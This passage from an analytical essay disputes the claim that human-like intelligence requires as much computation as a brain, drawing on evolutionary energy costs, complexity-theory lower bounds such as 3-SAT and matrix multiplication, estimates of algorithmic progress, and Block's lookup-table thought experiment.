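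The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, is the closest thing in physics to a fixed energy requirement for computation. Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf studied networks of simple model neurons and found that they lose about one bit of information per spike. Sandberg calculates that a brain would lose about 10^11 bits per second if each neuron spiked once per second. Erasing that many bits at the Landauer limit would take less than a billionth of a watt, which is far too little to support the complexity requirement.

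Stiefel and Coggan also make a concession that undermines their analogy. They allow that a machine that reproduced a brain's performance without its precise biological detail might be a thousand times more energy-efficient than a detailed simulation, though they say this would not solve the energy problem. But on the same kind of chip, leaving out detail presumably saves energy by reducing the number of operations. If so, they have accepted that a machine could match the brain's performance with a thousandth of the simulation's computation.

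### Would evolution keep a wasteful brain?

Biology offers a better reason than physics to think that the brain's computation is close to the minimum. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have removed any part whose benefits did not justify the energy it used. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, the adult human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 to 25 per cent of its energy at rest. The figure is 3 to 4 per cent for most mammals and about 87 per cent for a newborn human. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* points out that an animal also cannot save energy by reducing its brain's activity during a famine.

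Evolution also seems to have made such cuts in some species. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats, lived on a Mediterranean island with few predators and little food. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* reports that the brain of *Myotragus* was half the size of the brains of similar animals with the same body mass. If human intelligence were possible with a thousandth of the computation, even a small part of that reduction would have greatly benefited our ancestors.

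This makes it unlikely that the brain is poorly built, but it doesn't show that engineers need as much computation. Natural selection saves the resources needed to grow and run cells, and those are a poor guide to the number of operations. According to Sandberg's figures, only about 13 per cent of the brain's energy goes on spikes, while 38 per cent goes on keeping cells at their resting voltage. Evolution also has to use living cells and make an organism that builds itself from the inside. Some useful calculations, such as inverting a large matrix, need information from the whole network at once, which a computer can supply directly but neurons with only local signals can't. The brain might therefore be close to the best arrangement of neurons and still use far more operations than a good program would.

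The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo attacks the whole practice of inferring what AI needs from what the brain is like. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, asks us to suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for AI that transforms society. He argues that brains would look just as complex and efficient as they do now:

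- A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would have trouble getting through the birth canal, so evolution would favour intricate ways to achieve the same with less.
- A longer childhood gives an animal more time to be eaten, so it would pay to build in instincts instead of learning everything.
- Evolution tries out designs on millions of individuals anyway, so it gets its refinements almost free.
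- Much of the brain's complexity may serve to point behaviour towards reproduction, and add nothing to general ability.

The brain's complexity is almost no evidence about what AI needs if we would see the same brain whether or not AI needs that complexity. Kokotajlo compares this with flight. Aeroplanes fly even though they do not flap their wings, are less energy-efficient than birds, and we still lack a full theory of flapping flight. He collected data on early engines and found that powered flight arrived around when engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. He treats this as weak evidence that transformative AI will become feasible around when people can train brain-sized networks for as long as a human lifetime.

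Kokotajlo's argument does not show that AI could need much less computation than a brain, though it is sometimes taken to. His alternative to an intricate brain is a cruder, larger network that would do more computation, and he thinks that brute force makes up for missing insight. His argument counts against Stiefel and Coggan where they use "complexity" to mean intricacy, as when they demand a "comparably complex machine" and dismiss point neurons. Where they mean the number of operations, the case of flight, if anything, supports their view of the first machines that people will build, but it provides little evidence about the minimum computation required.

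Kokotajlo also says that a sound argument from the brain would have to show that some feature of the brain is probably necessary for the kind of AI in question, and that engineers will not work out how to reproduce it soon after they have large enough systems and enough training time. Stiefel and Coggan mostly just assert that the richness of neurons is necessary. On the second point, the memory-based neuron suggests that engineers can capture a good part of that richness with little computation.

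### Clever code and trained networks

Stiefel and Coggan reject shortcuts because they consider clever algorithms "neither robust, flexible nor adaptable". This is a fair complaint about programs written by hand, which can deal only with what their programmers thought of. A chess program that beats the world champion cannot play draughts unless somebody writes in the rules. The perceptron, a machine unveiled in 1958, could instead learn by adjusting the strength of its connections, but computers were too slow to take the idea much further. According to Quanta Magazine, computer scientists then neglected learning and wrote ever more detailed instructions, and the field went into a long decline.

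For a modern network, programmers write a fairly short program that sets up the network and its training, rather than rules for each situation. The training data then determine the values of the parameters, which can number in the billions. In 2023, Stiefel and Coggan described deep learning as a specialised solution for classification and chatbots as combining their training data, which is now a poor description of what these networks do. Even Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who believe that machines will never have general intelligence, wrote in October 2026 that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review their output.

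Stiefel and Coggan could instead complain that trained networks handle only situations that resemble their training data. But the argument is incomplete without a link between this failing and the amount of computation, because a rigid program does not become flexible when it runs on a faster chip. Kokotajlo offers some evidence for such a link, noting that neural networks need less data to learn as they get bigger. Larger networks therefore seem to be somewhat more flexible, which suggests that a very small one would adapt badly. This is no reason to think that a network must be as large as a human brain, and better training methods might achieve the same flexibility at a smaller size.

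### A definition or a prediction

It is hard to tell whether Stiefel and Coggan mean the complexity requirement as a definition or as a prediction. When they refuse to count shortcuts, they seem to be deciding how to use the word "intelligence". But they also say that human-like intelligence will "not likely" emerge from simplified versions of the brain, which sounds like a prediction that could be wrong.

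Suppose a system runs on 10^12 FLOP/s, a hundredth of a V100 and a tenth of Carlsmith's lowest figure for the brain, yet learns unfamiliar jobs as well as people do, works as fast as they do, and recovers from its mistakes. This system refutes the requirement if the requirement is a prediction. If it is a definition, the system doesn't count as intelligent, but the requirement no longer predicts what machines can do. A machine that could run a company or design weapons on the power of a laptop would matter just as much if we didn't call it intelligent, and the energy argument would give no reason to think it can't be built.

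The prediction is therefore the more interesting reading, and testing it would require agreeing in advance on a figure for the brain's computation. A machine with human abilities that ran on 10^16 FLOP/s would not settle the question, because that figure is within Carlsmith's range. One that ran on 10^12 FLOP/s, below that range, would be strong evidence against the prediction. Powerful computers that lack general intelligence, such as Frontier, do not count against the requirement, because it is only a necessary condition.

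### The claim that no amount of computation is enough

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a more radical argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They restate the thesis of their 2022 book that a machine with general intelligence is mathematically impossible, whatever its speed or hardware. They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and that mathematics can model complex systems such as the brain only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce what a brain does.

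Landgrebe and Smith's argument does not support the complexity requirement, because if they are right, a machine with a million times the brain's FLOP/s would still not be generally intelligent. Sceptics about AI might nevertheless be tempted to use both the argument and the requirement. Stiefel and Coggan, by contrast, see energy use as the main obstacle.

The formal part of the case rests on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over a long time in a single case equals the average over many cases at one time. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But over many rounds, a single gambler's wealth is typically multiplied by √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95 a round, so almost everyone is eventually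 ruined even though the group's average wealth grows.

Machine learning depends on averages of this kind. Training looks for a function f that makes the average error on n examples small:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far the network's answer f(xᵢ) is from the correct answer yᵢ. A low value is a reason to expect good answers on future cases only if they come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are not ergodic, so the future will always differ from the training data and good results in training do not guarantee good answers later.

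The gambling example does not support this conclusion very well. The process is not ergodic, yet a one-line program models it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, so something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model. Having no guarantee of success also does not mean failing, and people face the same changing world without a guarantee. They answer that the human brain can respond adequately to such processes without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. But Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they must accept that a physical system does this. Evolution produced that system without a mathematical model of it, and they need to explain why engineers could not do the same.

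They also consider the objection that a computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain. They reply that this principle is a conjecture, and that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state for a brain's roughly 10^26 particles. The second point is surely right in practice. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. Requiring such a model seems too strict, because a perfect simulation of a person would be as intelligent as that person, who cannot predict the environment either.

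William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, had made a similar complaint about the book. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) points out that "cannot" might mean either that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems or that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim but, in his view, argue only for the first. They compare their result to the halting problem, where it has been proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but they give no proof of that kind. According to Rapaport, they rely instead on the failures of known methods and on the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that no sufficient revolution in mathematics will come.

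The 2026 paper does not cite Rapaport or fill this gap. In it, Landgrebe and Smith write that they "do not think" the human mind can create the mathematics required, which is an opinion about human abilities and not a theorem.

Rapaport also denies that general intelligence requires a perfect model of a brain. A machine has to perform within the range of human ability, but it may do so in its own way. Every model leaves something out, and he argues that this is an advantage, since a balloonist who tried to follow every atom of the gas would never fly. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who shows that no ladder can reach the moon but has not thought of rockets. In 2023 he thought that language models only appeared to understand. His claim that the impossibility argument fails is compatible with general intelligence being very hard to build.

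Landgrebe and Smith also attack the evidence from benchmarks. They point out that in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, and some models could reproduce solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests cannot prove that an ability is absent. Their one prediction is that models will be unable to cope with word sequences missing from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any long question is a sequence that nobody has written before, and language models routinely answer such questions. Landgrebe and Smith may mean that models will fail in new kinds of situation. That could be tested, but only if they said beforehand which situations count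 as new.

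## When less computation gives the same result

A computer can find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to a million by adding them one at a time, which takes 999,999 additions. It can also use the formula n(n + 1)/2, which takes one addition, one multiplication and one division. The formula works because the numbers form 500,000 pairs (1 with 1,000,000, 2 with 999,999 and so on) that each add up to 1,000,001. Both methods give 500,000,500,000, but the first takes 333,333 times as many operations.

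This shortcut is right for every n, so it isn't brittle, but it depends on the numbers being consecutive. Any method for adding up a million unrelated payments into a bank account has to read every payment. If it skipped one, changing that payment would change the correct total but not the method's answer.

Such a proof establishes a lower bound, meaning that every method, including those nobody has thought of yet, needs at least a certain amount of work. Stiefel and Coggan's complexity requirement is in effect a lower bound for general intelligence, but they posit it without a proof. Nobody knows whether the brain's computation is like the bank payments or like the consecutive numbers.

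### Proofs that nothing faster exists

Sorting is one of the few useful tasks with an easily proved lower bound on computation. A thousand items can be arranged in 1000! different orders (1000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1). Comparing two items has two possible results, so in the worst case a comparison rules out no more than half of the orders still possible. Finding the right order with certainty therefore takes at least log₂(1000!), or about 8,530, comparisons. The standard method uses roughly 10,000, which is already close to the best possible.

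But the proof covers only methods that work by comparing items. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that a program can sort faster if it knows what kind of items it has. For example, it can sort exam marks between 0 and 100 by counting how many students got each mark and writing the marks out in order, without comparing any two. The complexity requirement is supposed to hold for all methods, so a lower bound that covers only some of them can't establish it.

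### A shortcut that few experts expected

For most problems that matter, nobody has a useful lower bound, so researchers rely on conjectures. One of the most important concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition involves at most three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

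The obvious method for solving 3-SAT tries all 2ⁿ settings of the n variables, which for 100 variables means about 10^30. By August 2026 the record was about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of open problems. That is about 4 × 10^11 steps for 100 variables, though each extra variable still adds about 31 per cent to the number of steps.

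Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999, the conjecture that researchers could lower that percentage but never bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, called a conjecture of this kind reasonable because more than 50 years of effort had barely improved on brute force in the worst case. Hundreds of studies came to rely on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), although Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had publicly doubted it for years.

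In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O allows for a constant factor. Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √log n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the average increase in computation per extra variable eventually falls below any fixed percentage. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) proved that the saving extends to every search in which a computer can check a proposed answer step by step.

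The shortcut has no practical use so far. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before the new method beats the older ones. Even after his improvements, and for an easier class of problems with as many conditions as variables, the problem must have about 2^420 conditions, or roughly 10^126. The observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms. He also proved that no algorithm in a broad family that includes Anthropic's can gain anything on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

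The refutation overturned less theory than some headlines suggested. Brunner and colleagues showed that many of the hardness results that depended on the hypothesis still hold, with very slightly weaker exponents, if researchers instead assume a more cautious conjecture from 1990.

The P versus NP question remains open. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently, such as Sudoku, and P is the class of problems it can also solve efficiently. "Efficiently" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. The new 3-SAT algorithms are far slower than that. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, reports that essentially all specialists work on the assumption that P and NP differ. They have no proof of this, just as they had none for the Exponential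 Time Hypothesis.

### A shortcut with a proven limit

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method for two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the answer needs n of them. In 1969 Volker Strassen found that two 2-by-2 matrices need only seven multiplications instead of eight. Dividing larger matrices into blocks and applying his method repeatedly makes the number of multiplications grow as about n^2.807. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* recounts that researchers then spent half a century lowering the exponent to 2.371. Many of them expected it to reach 2, which is the lowest possible value because the answer has n² entries.

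In October 2026, OpenAI's AI found methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4, or 2.25. In November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent. It also proved that for n × n matrices, any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions and subtractions.

| Method | Multiplications for two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices | Growth when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
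| School method | 1,073,741,824 | 8 times |
| Strassen's method | 282,475,249 | 7 times |
| Proven minimum | 2,965,821 | about 4.8 times |

The exponent is now known exactly, but at any given size the best known method can still use many more multiplications than the proven minimum. For 4-by-4 matrices, the formula gives a minimum of 12 multiplications. Kasanmascheff notes in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve got down to 48 in 2025, one fewer than Strassen.

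The proof works by contradiction, starting from the task of checking whether a list contains any repeats. If matrices could be multiplied with an exponent below 9/4, it would be possible to compress many separate list-checking networks into one. Repeating the compression could then make that network smaller than the minimum size needed for the task.

That minimum size for list-checking was itself a discovery. It implies that a circuit of logic gates needs at least n(log n)^a gates to check a list of size n, where a is a positive constant. This is only slightly more than n, but earlier researchers had never proved that the number of gates must grow faster than the list for general circuits and problems of this kind, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Williams calls the question almost a "black hole" for research since the early 1970s. Infobae's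 *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) quotes Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, who thinks the result may matter more than the one about matrices. He guesses that it has raised the chance that someone will eventually settle P versus NP from perhaps 1 per cent to perhaps 5.

### How much of this carries over to thinking

Nobody has proved a lower bound on the computation needed for any broad cognitive ability. It took half a century to prove that checking a list for repeats needs slightly more than n gates, so a proof that general intelligence needs 10^15 FLOP/s is a very long way off. It isn't even clear what such a proof would have to show, because it would need an exact statement of which outputs count as correct for every input. We have such a statement for sorting, but not for holding a conversation or learning a new job.

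The theory also ignores constant factors, which are central to this dispute. Lower bounds like those above mostly describe how work grows as problems get larger, and two machines can have the same growth rate even if one does a thousand times more work than the other. The claim that a machine could match a person with a thousandth of the brain's computation is about a constant factor, at the modest problem sizes that people actually face.

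Most hardness results also concern finding the exact answer in the worst case, but people rarely need an exact answer or a method that handles the worst case. In the travelling salesman problem, a standard example of a problem that is hard in the worst case, the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Branwen notes that by 2007 somebody had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474 per cent of the best possible length. According to lecture notes from MIT, computers often solve 3-SAT and related problems very efficiently in practice.

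*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, argues that hard problems limit every possible intelligence. That may be so, but people do not solve these problems either, so the problems' hardness does not explain why matching a person should take a lot of computation. In a passage that Branwen quotes, Aaronson similarly argues that robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity.

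The 3-SAT result should make everyone less confident that no shortcuts exist. The problem has an exact definition, and able people worked on it for half a century, yet most of them guessed wrong. Nobody has studied general intelligence with anything like that precision, so Stiefel and Coggan have less reason to be sure than the experts on 3-SAT had. This is a reason to be unsure, but it isn't evidence that a large shortcut exists. The 3-SAT method starts to save computation only at 10^126 conditions, so it won't help anyone build general intelligence with less computation than a brain uses.

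The result about matrices does not support the complexity requirement, because it sets a minimum only for the main operation in today's AI, not for the whole task. The proof covers exact multiplication of any two matrices, but a designer can use smaller matrices, fill them mostly with zeros and skip those, accept approximate products, or find a network that needs fewer multiplications.

### Paying with memory or with training

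Many shortcuts save computation by using more of another resource. The simplest is to store answers in memory. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it. A program that recalculates the earlier numbers every time it needs them performs about 12.6 billion additions to find the fiftieth. If it stores each number it finds, it needs only 48. In the extreme case, the program is a lookup table, which stores every answer in advance and calculates nothing.

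Storing answers only helps if the program can find them again quickly, and here too a faster method went unnoticed for a long time. In 1985 Andrew Yao studied hash tables, a common way to store and find data. He conjectured that in a nearly full table the worst searches must take time proportional to x, where x measures how full the table is. Forty years later Andrew Krapivin, a student who had never heard of the conjecture, built a hash table whose worst searches take time proportional to only (log x)². According to a Quanta Magazine article that SoylentNews (2025) reposted, he and his colleagues also proved that this is the best possible result for Yao's problem.

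Doing more computation during training can also reduce the computation a program needs afterward. Andy Jones measured this tradeoff in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using programs that learned the board game Hex. Such a program can play better by training longer or by searching through more possible continuations before each move. Jones found that ten times as much computation in training allowed a program to play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computation per game. The tradeoff held until the program no longer searched at all and chose each move after a single pass through its network.

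The complexity requirement doesn't count memory or training, so a designer can get below the brain's figure by using more of either, without necessarily reducing the total resources needed. Whether the total falls depends on how often people use the system. Training ResNet-152, an image classifier, took a billion times as much computation as labelling one picture, so training accounts for more than half of the total until the system has labelled a billion pictures. For a system that answers questions all day for millions of people, training soon becomes a small part of the computation per answer.

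People who think general intelligence requires as much computation as a brain could fairly reply that evolution and childhood also did much of the brain's work in advance, yet an adult brain still performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second. That is a reason to doubt that training removes the need for computation altogether. But it doesn't establish how far training can reduce that need in a machine, which can train on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes and store it in memory that needs no energy to maintain.

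### How fast the cost has fallen

Engineers have been finding practical shortcuts like these quickly. "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, 750 times less.

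The price of a given level of AI performance can fall because chips get cheaper, because companies accept smaller profits, or because a better method does the same job with less computation. Only the last is a shortcut. Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They found that this price had been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To remove the effect of profit margins, they looked only at models whose weights anyone can download, since many companies compete to run those. They then divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining improvement, about 3 times a year, is their estimate of the contribution from better methods.

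Even a threefold reduction each year, if it continued, would cut the computation needed for a given benchmark score a thousandfold in a little over six years. Such a rate is hard to reconcile with the premise that the same output always takes the same amount of computation. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because a benchmark covers a narrow range of tasks, and a small model that matches a larger one on science questions may be worse at nearly everything else.

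A second study gives more reason for caution. Earlier researchers had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and another group of colleagues looked for the source of this improvement. They removed the period's main innovations from small models one by one and measured how much more computation training then needed. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of 10, and they estimated that those they didn't test would add less than another factor of 10.

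Most of the unexplained improvement depended on scale. When they compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. Allowing for this, they could account for a 6,930-fold improvement, most of it from the switch to transformers. They concluded that progress for small models has been far slower than people had assumed.

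The fall in the computation needed for a given result is strong evidence that today's systems use far more than they need. But some of the largest gains came from methods that make better use of a lot of computation, and these help much less when only a little is available. The trend is therefore not good evidence that the amount needed is tiny, or that a small computer will eventually do what a data centre does now. That would be a more natural conclusion if most improvements had helped models of every size equally.

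### Whether anyone could find the program

A small program with human abilities might exist and still be practically impossible to find. Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking may be a kind of computation, so a suitable program is possible in principle. But they use a theorem to argue that no one can obtain it in a reasonable time by learning from data.

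They give the learner very generous conditions. An imaginary engineer has error-free examples of what people do in various situations and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than random choice would:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in that situation. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. The margin ε(n) can be very small, as long as it does not shrink faster than one divided by some fixed power of n.

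The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem at least as hard as everything in NP. In that problem, someone receives examples from an unknown source and must tell whether some short program reproduces them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. They are promised that one of the two is true. They could run the engineer's method on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If it beat chance, a perfect short program must exist. So if the engineer could always succeed quickly, computers could solve every NP problem efficiently with the help of random numbers, and hardly any specialist believes they can.

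The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- NP problems have no efficient solution, even with random numbers. This is unproved, but the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis leaves it standing, because the new algorithms are not efficient in this sense.
- "Reasonable time" means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, as situations get more and more complicated without limit.
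- The learning method must work whatever the source of the examples is, provided that some short program fits them.

Michael Guerzhoy disputed the last of these in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). Human behaviour is one particular source of examples, or at most a family of similar ones. The proof works only if the source can be arbitrary, so that it can include the deliberately awkward examples that make the NP problem hard. Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to prove that learning this particular kind of behaviour is hard. They would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to favour some patterns over others, because that bias may happen to suit human behaviour well.

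Guerzhoy seems to be right, because the proof uses no facts about people. Every step would still hold if human behaviour were replaced with that of a pocket calculator, yet machines learn simple arithmetic from examples without much trouble. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that nobody has shown human behaviour to be one of the easy cases either. That is true, but then the theorem doesn't settle whether human behaviour is easy or hard to learn.

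Even a repaired theorem would do little to support Stiefel and Coggan's argument, because it would limit how quickly anyone can find the program and how long the program can be, but not how much the program computes when it runs.

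## Lookup tables, speed and limits on resources

A machine that held conversations using only a lookup table would be the extreme case of saving computation by storing answers. Philosophers have long debated whether such a machine would be intelligent. Most say no, which implies that they think intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers. Stiefel and Coggan agree, but they require a minimum amount of computation, whereas the philosophical arguments mostly set a maximum on the memory and time a mind can use.

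### A machine that stores every conversation

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) gives the standard description of such a machine. A huge team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one of the two people always responds sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types its fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

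This machine would do well in Turing's imitation game, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and looks like a genius to anyone who doesn't know he is copying each one's moves against the other.

Block objects that the machine does almost nothing with its input. He says that it lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs, though he admits that he cannot say much about what that richness is. He does not require a machine to think as people do, and would call Martians intelligent even if they reasoned in a very different way. Nor is his objection simply that somebody else came up with the replies, since he thinks a table that came about by accident would be just as unintelligent. One reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts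 that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows this.

If the programmers arranged the table as a tree that branches at every letter, the machine would take one step for each letter the judge typed, or perhaps five steps a second. It would match a person's replies with less than a hundred-trillionth of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for a brain's tasks. If the machine is not intelligent, one might conclude that intelligence takes a lot of computation, which would support Stiefel and Coggan.

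But Block cares about the kind of processing, not the amount. He also imagines a computer that predicts what you will type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It would do vastly more computation than a brain, but he doubts that it would be intelligent either, because it would be computing trajectories rather than thinking about the question. He admits he has not fully argued for this. His conclusion here is harder to accept than his verdict on the lookup table, because the simulation would work out replies to questions nobody had anticipated.

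### How large the table would have to be

Block considers the objection that his machine is too big to build. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the table would need (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Block thinks this doesn't matter, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

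However, Turing probably did not mean his game as a definition of thinking. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who point out that Turing needed only the claim that, in the actual world, machines that do well in the game think. Anyone who uses the game as evidence in this way has good reason to ask whether the lookup table could exist.

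A much simpler task than conversation already needs an impossible table. Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, imagines a person in a room who cannot add. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back the sum. Levesque compares two books that would make this possible:

- **Book A** has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, the section given by the second, and so on, and copies out the sum printed there. The book needs (10^10)^20, or 10^200, entries. Even if the universe had 10^100 atoms, as Levesque generously allows, each atom would have to hold another 10^100 numbers.
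- **Book B** is a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits and four short procedures for working through the columns and carrying. The person looks up a single-digit sum 600 times and then has the answer.

Someone who memorised Book A would only be looking up sums, but Levesque argues that someone who memorised Book B would have learned to add. He uses this comparison to challenge the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle claims that the man could memorise the book and still not understand any Chinese. Levesque replies that this depends on the book. We can easily picture someone memorising Book A without learning anything, but Book A cannot exist. He also considers whether a trickier book, small enough to exist, might give correct sums without adding, and concludes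 that this behaviour requires a real ability to add.

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, calculated how long a conversation a table could cover. The formula in Shieber (2014), *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, is

t = log₂(αr³) / β

Here r is the radius of the store, α is how densely it holds information (adjusted for the volume of a sphere), and αr³ is the number of bits it can hold. The rate of information in speech, β, is about 16.7 bits per second, or 200 words a minute at five bits a word. Five bits is far less than it would take to specify a word chosen at random, so the figure already allows for how predictable English is. For most of his estimates, Shieber assumes that the store holds one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres across, which is far denser than any real storage.

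| Size of the store | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The universe | 36.6 seconds |
| The universe, if it were ten times older | 37.2 seconds |
| Small enough for a signal to cross it in time | 27.1 seconds |
| The Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| A radius of one mile, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The judge's words determine the machine's replies, so the table could list only what the judge says. The whole conversation could then perhaps be twice as long, but it would still last barely more than a minute. Even if the universe were ten times older, the conversation could be only slightly longer, because each extra second of speech multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000.

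This growth is exponential, meaning that adding a fixed amount to the length of the conversation multiplies the resources needed by a fixed factor. Polynomial growth, the standard of efficiency in the P versus NP question, is no faster than a fixed power of the length. If a program's memory grew as the square of the length, for example, a two-hour conversation would need four times as much memory as a one-hour one. Aaronson compares the difference between polynomial and exponential growth to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

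Aaronson concludes from the table that anyone who claims a computer could never pass Turing's test has to talk about resources. A conversation of limited length has a finite number of possible courses, so a table for it exists in the mathematical sense, and an opponent has to argue that every program that works would be too large or too slow. His second conclusion concerns Searle, whose critics say that he encourages us to picture something like the giant table, which of course would understand nothing. They reply that a compact program that talked equally well would be different, because it could hardly be so compact without representing concepts and being able to learn and reason. Aaronson is reluctant to endorse this reply, but he finds it extremely interesting because it would mean that one system has a mind and another with the same behaviour lacks one because of how the resources they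 need grow.

Shieber is less hesitant. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) proposes that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and argues that a judge can check this without looking inside the machine. Suppose the judge picks 1,000 tests at random from all possible ones of about a minute, and the machine responds sensibly in more than three-quarters of them. If the machine can handle fewer than half of all such tests, the chance of this result is less than one in 10^27. A machine that can handle at least half of them cannot be using a table, because the table would not fit in the universe. Human judges do not choose their questions at random, so a real test would be somewhat weaker evidence.

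Block suggests that a smaller table with some clever tricks could match most people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. McDermott doubts it. A program can save space by storing the judge's name once instead of keeping a separate branch for every name, but he says nobody has proposed a way to shrink the table significantly without serious research into how people use language and knowledge. If he is right, a table compressed enough to fit into a real computer would no longer be the simple machine Block described, because the compression methods would do much of what we ordinarily call thinking.

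### Could a table inherit a mind?

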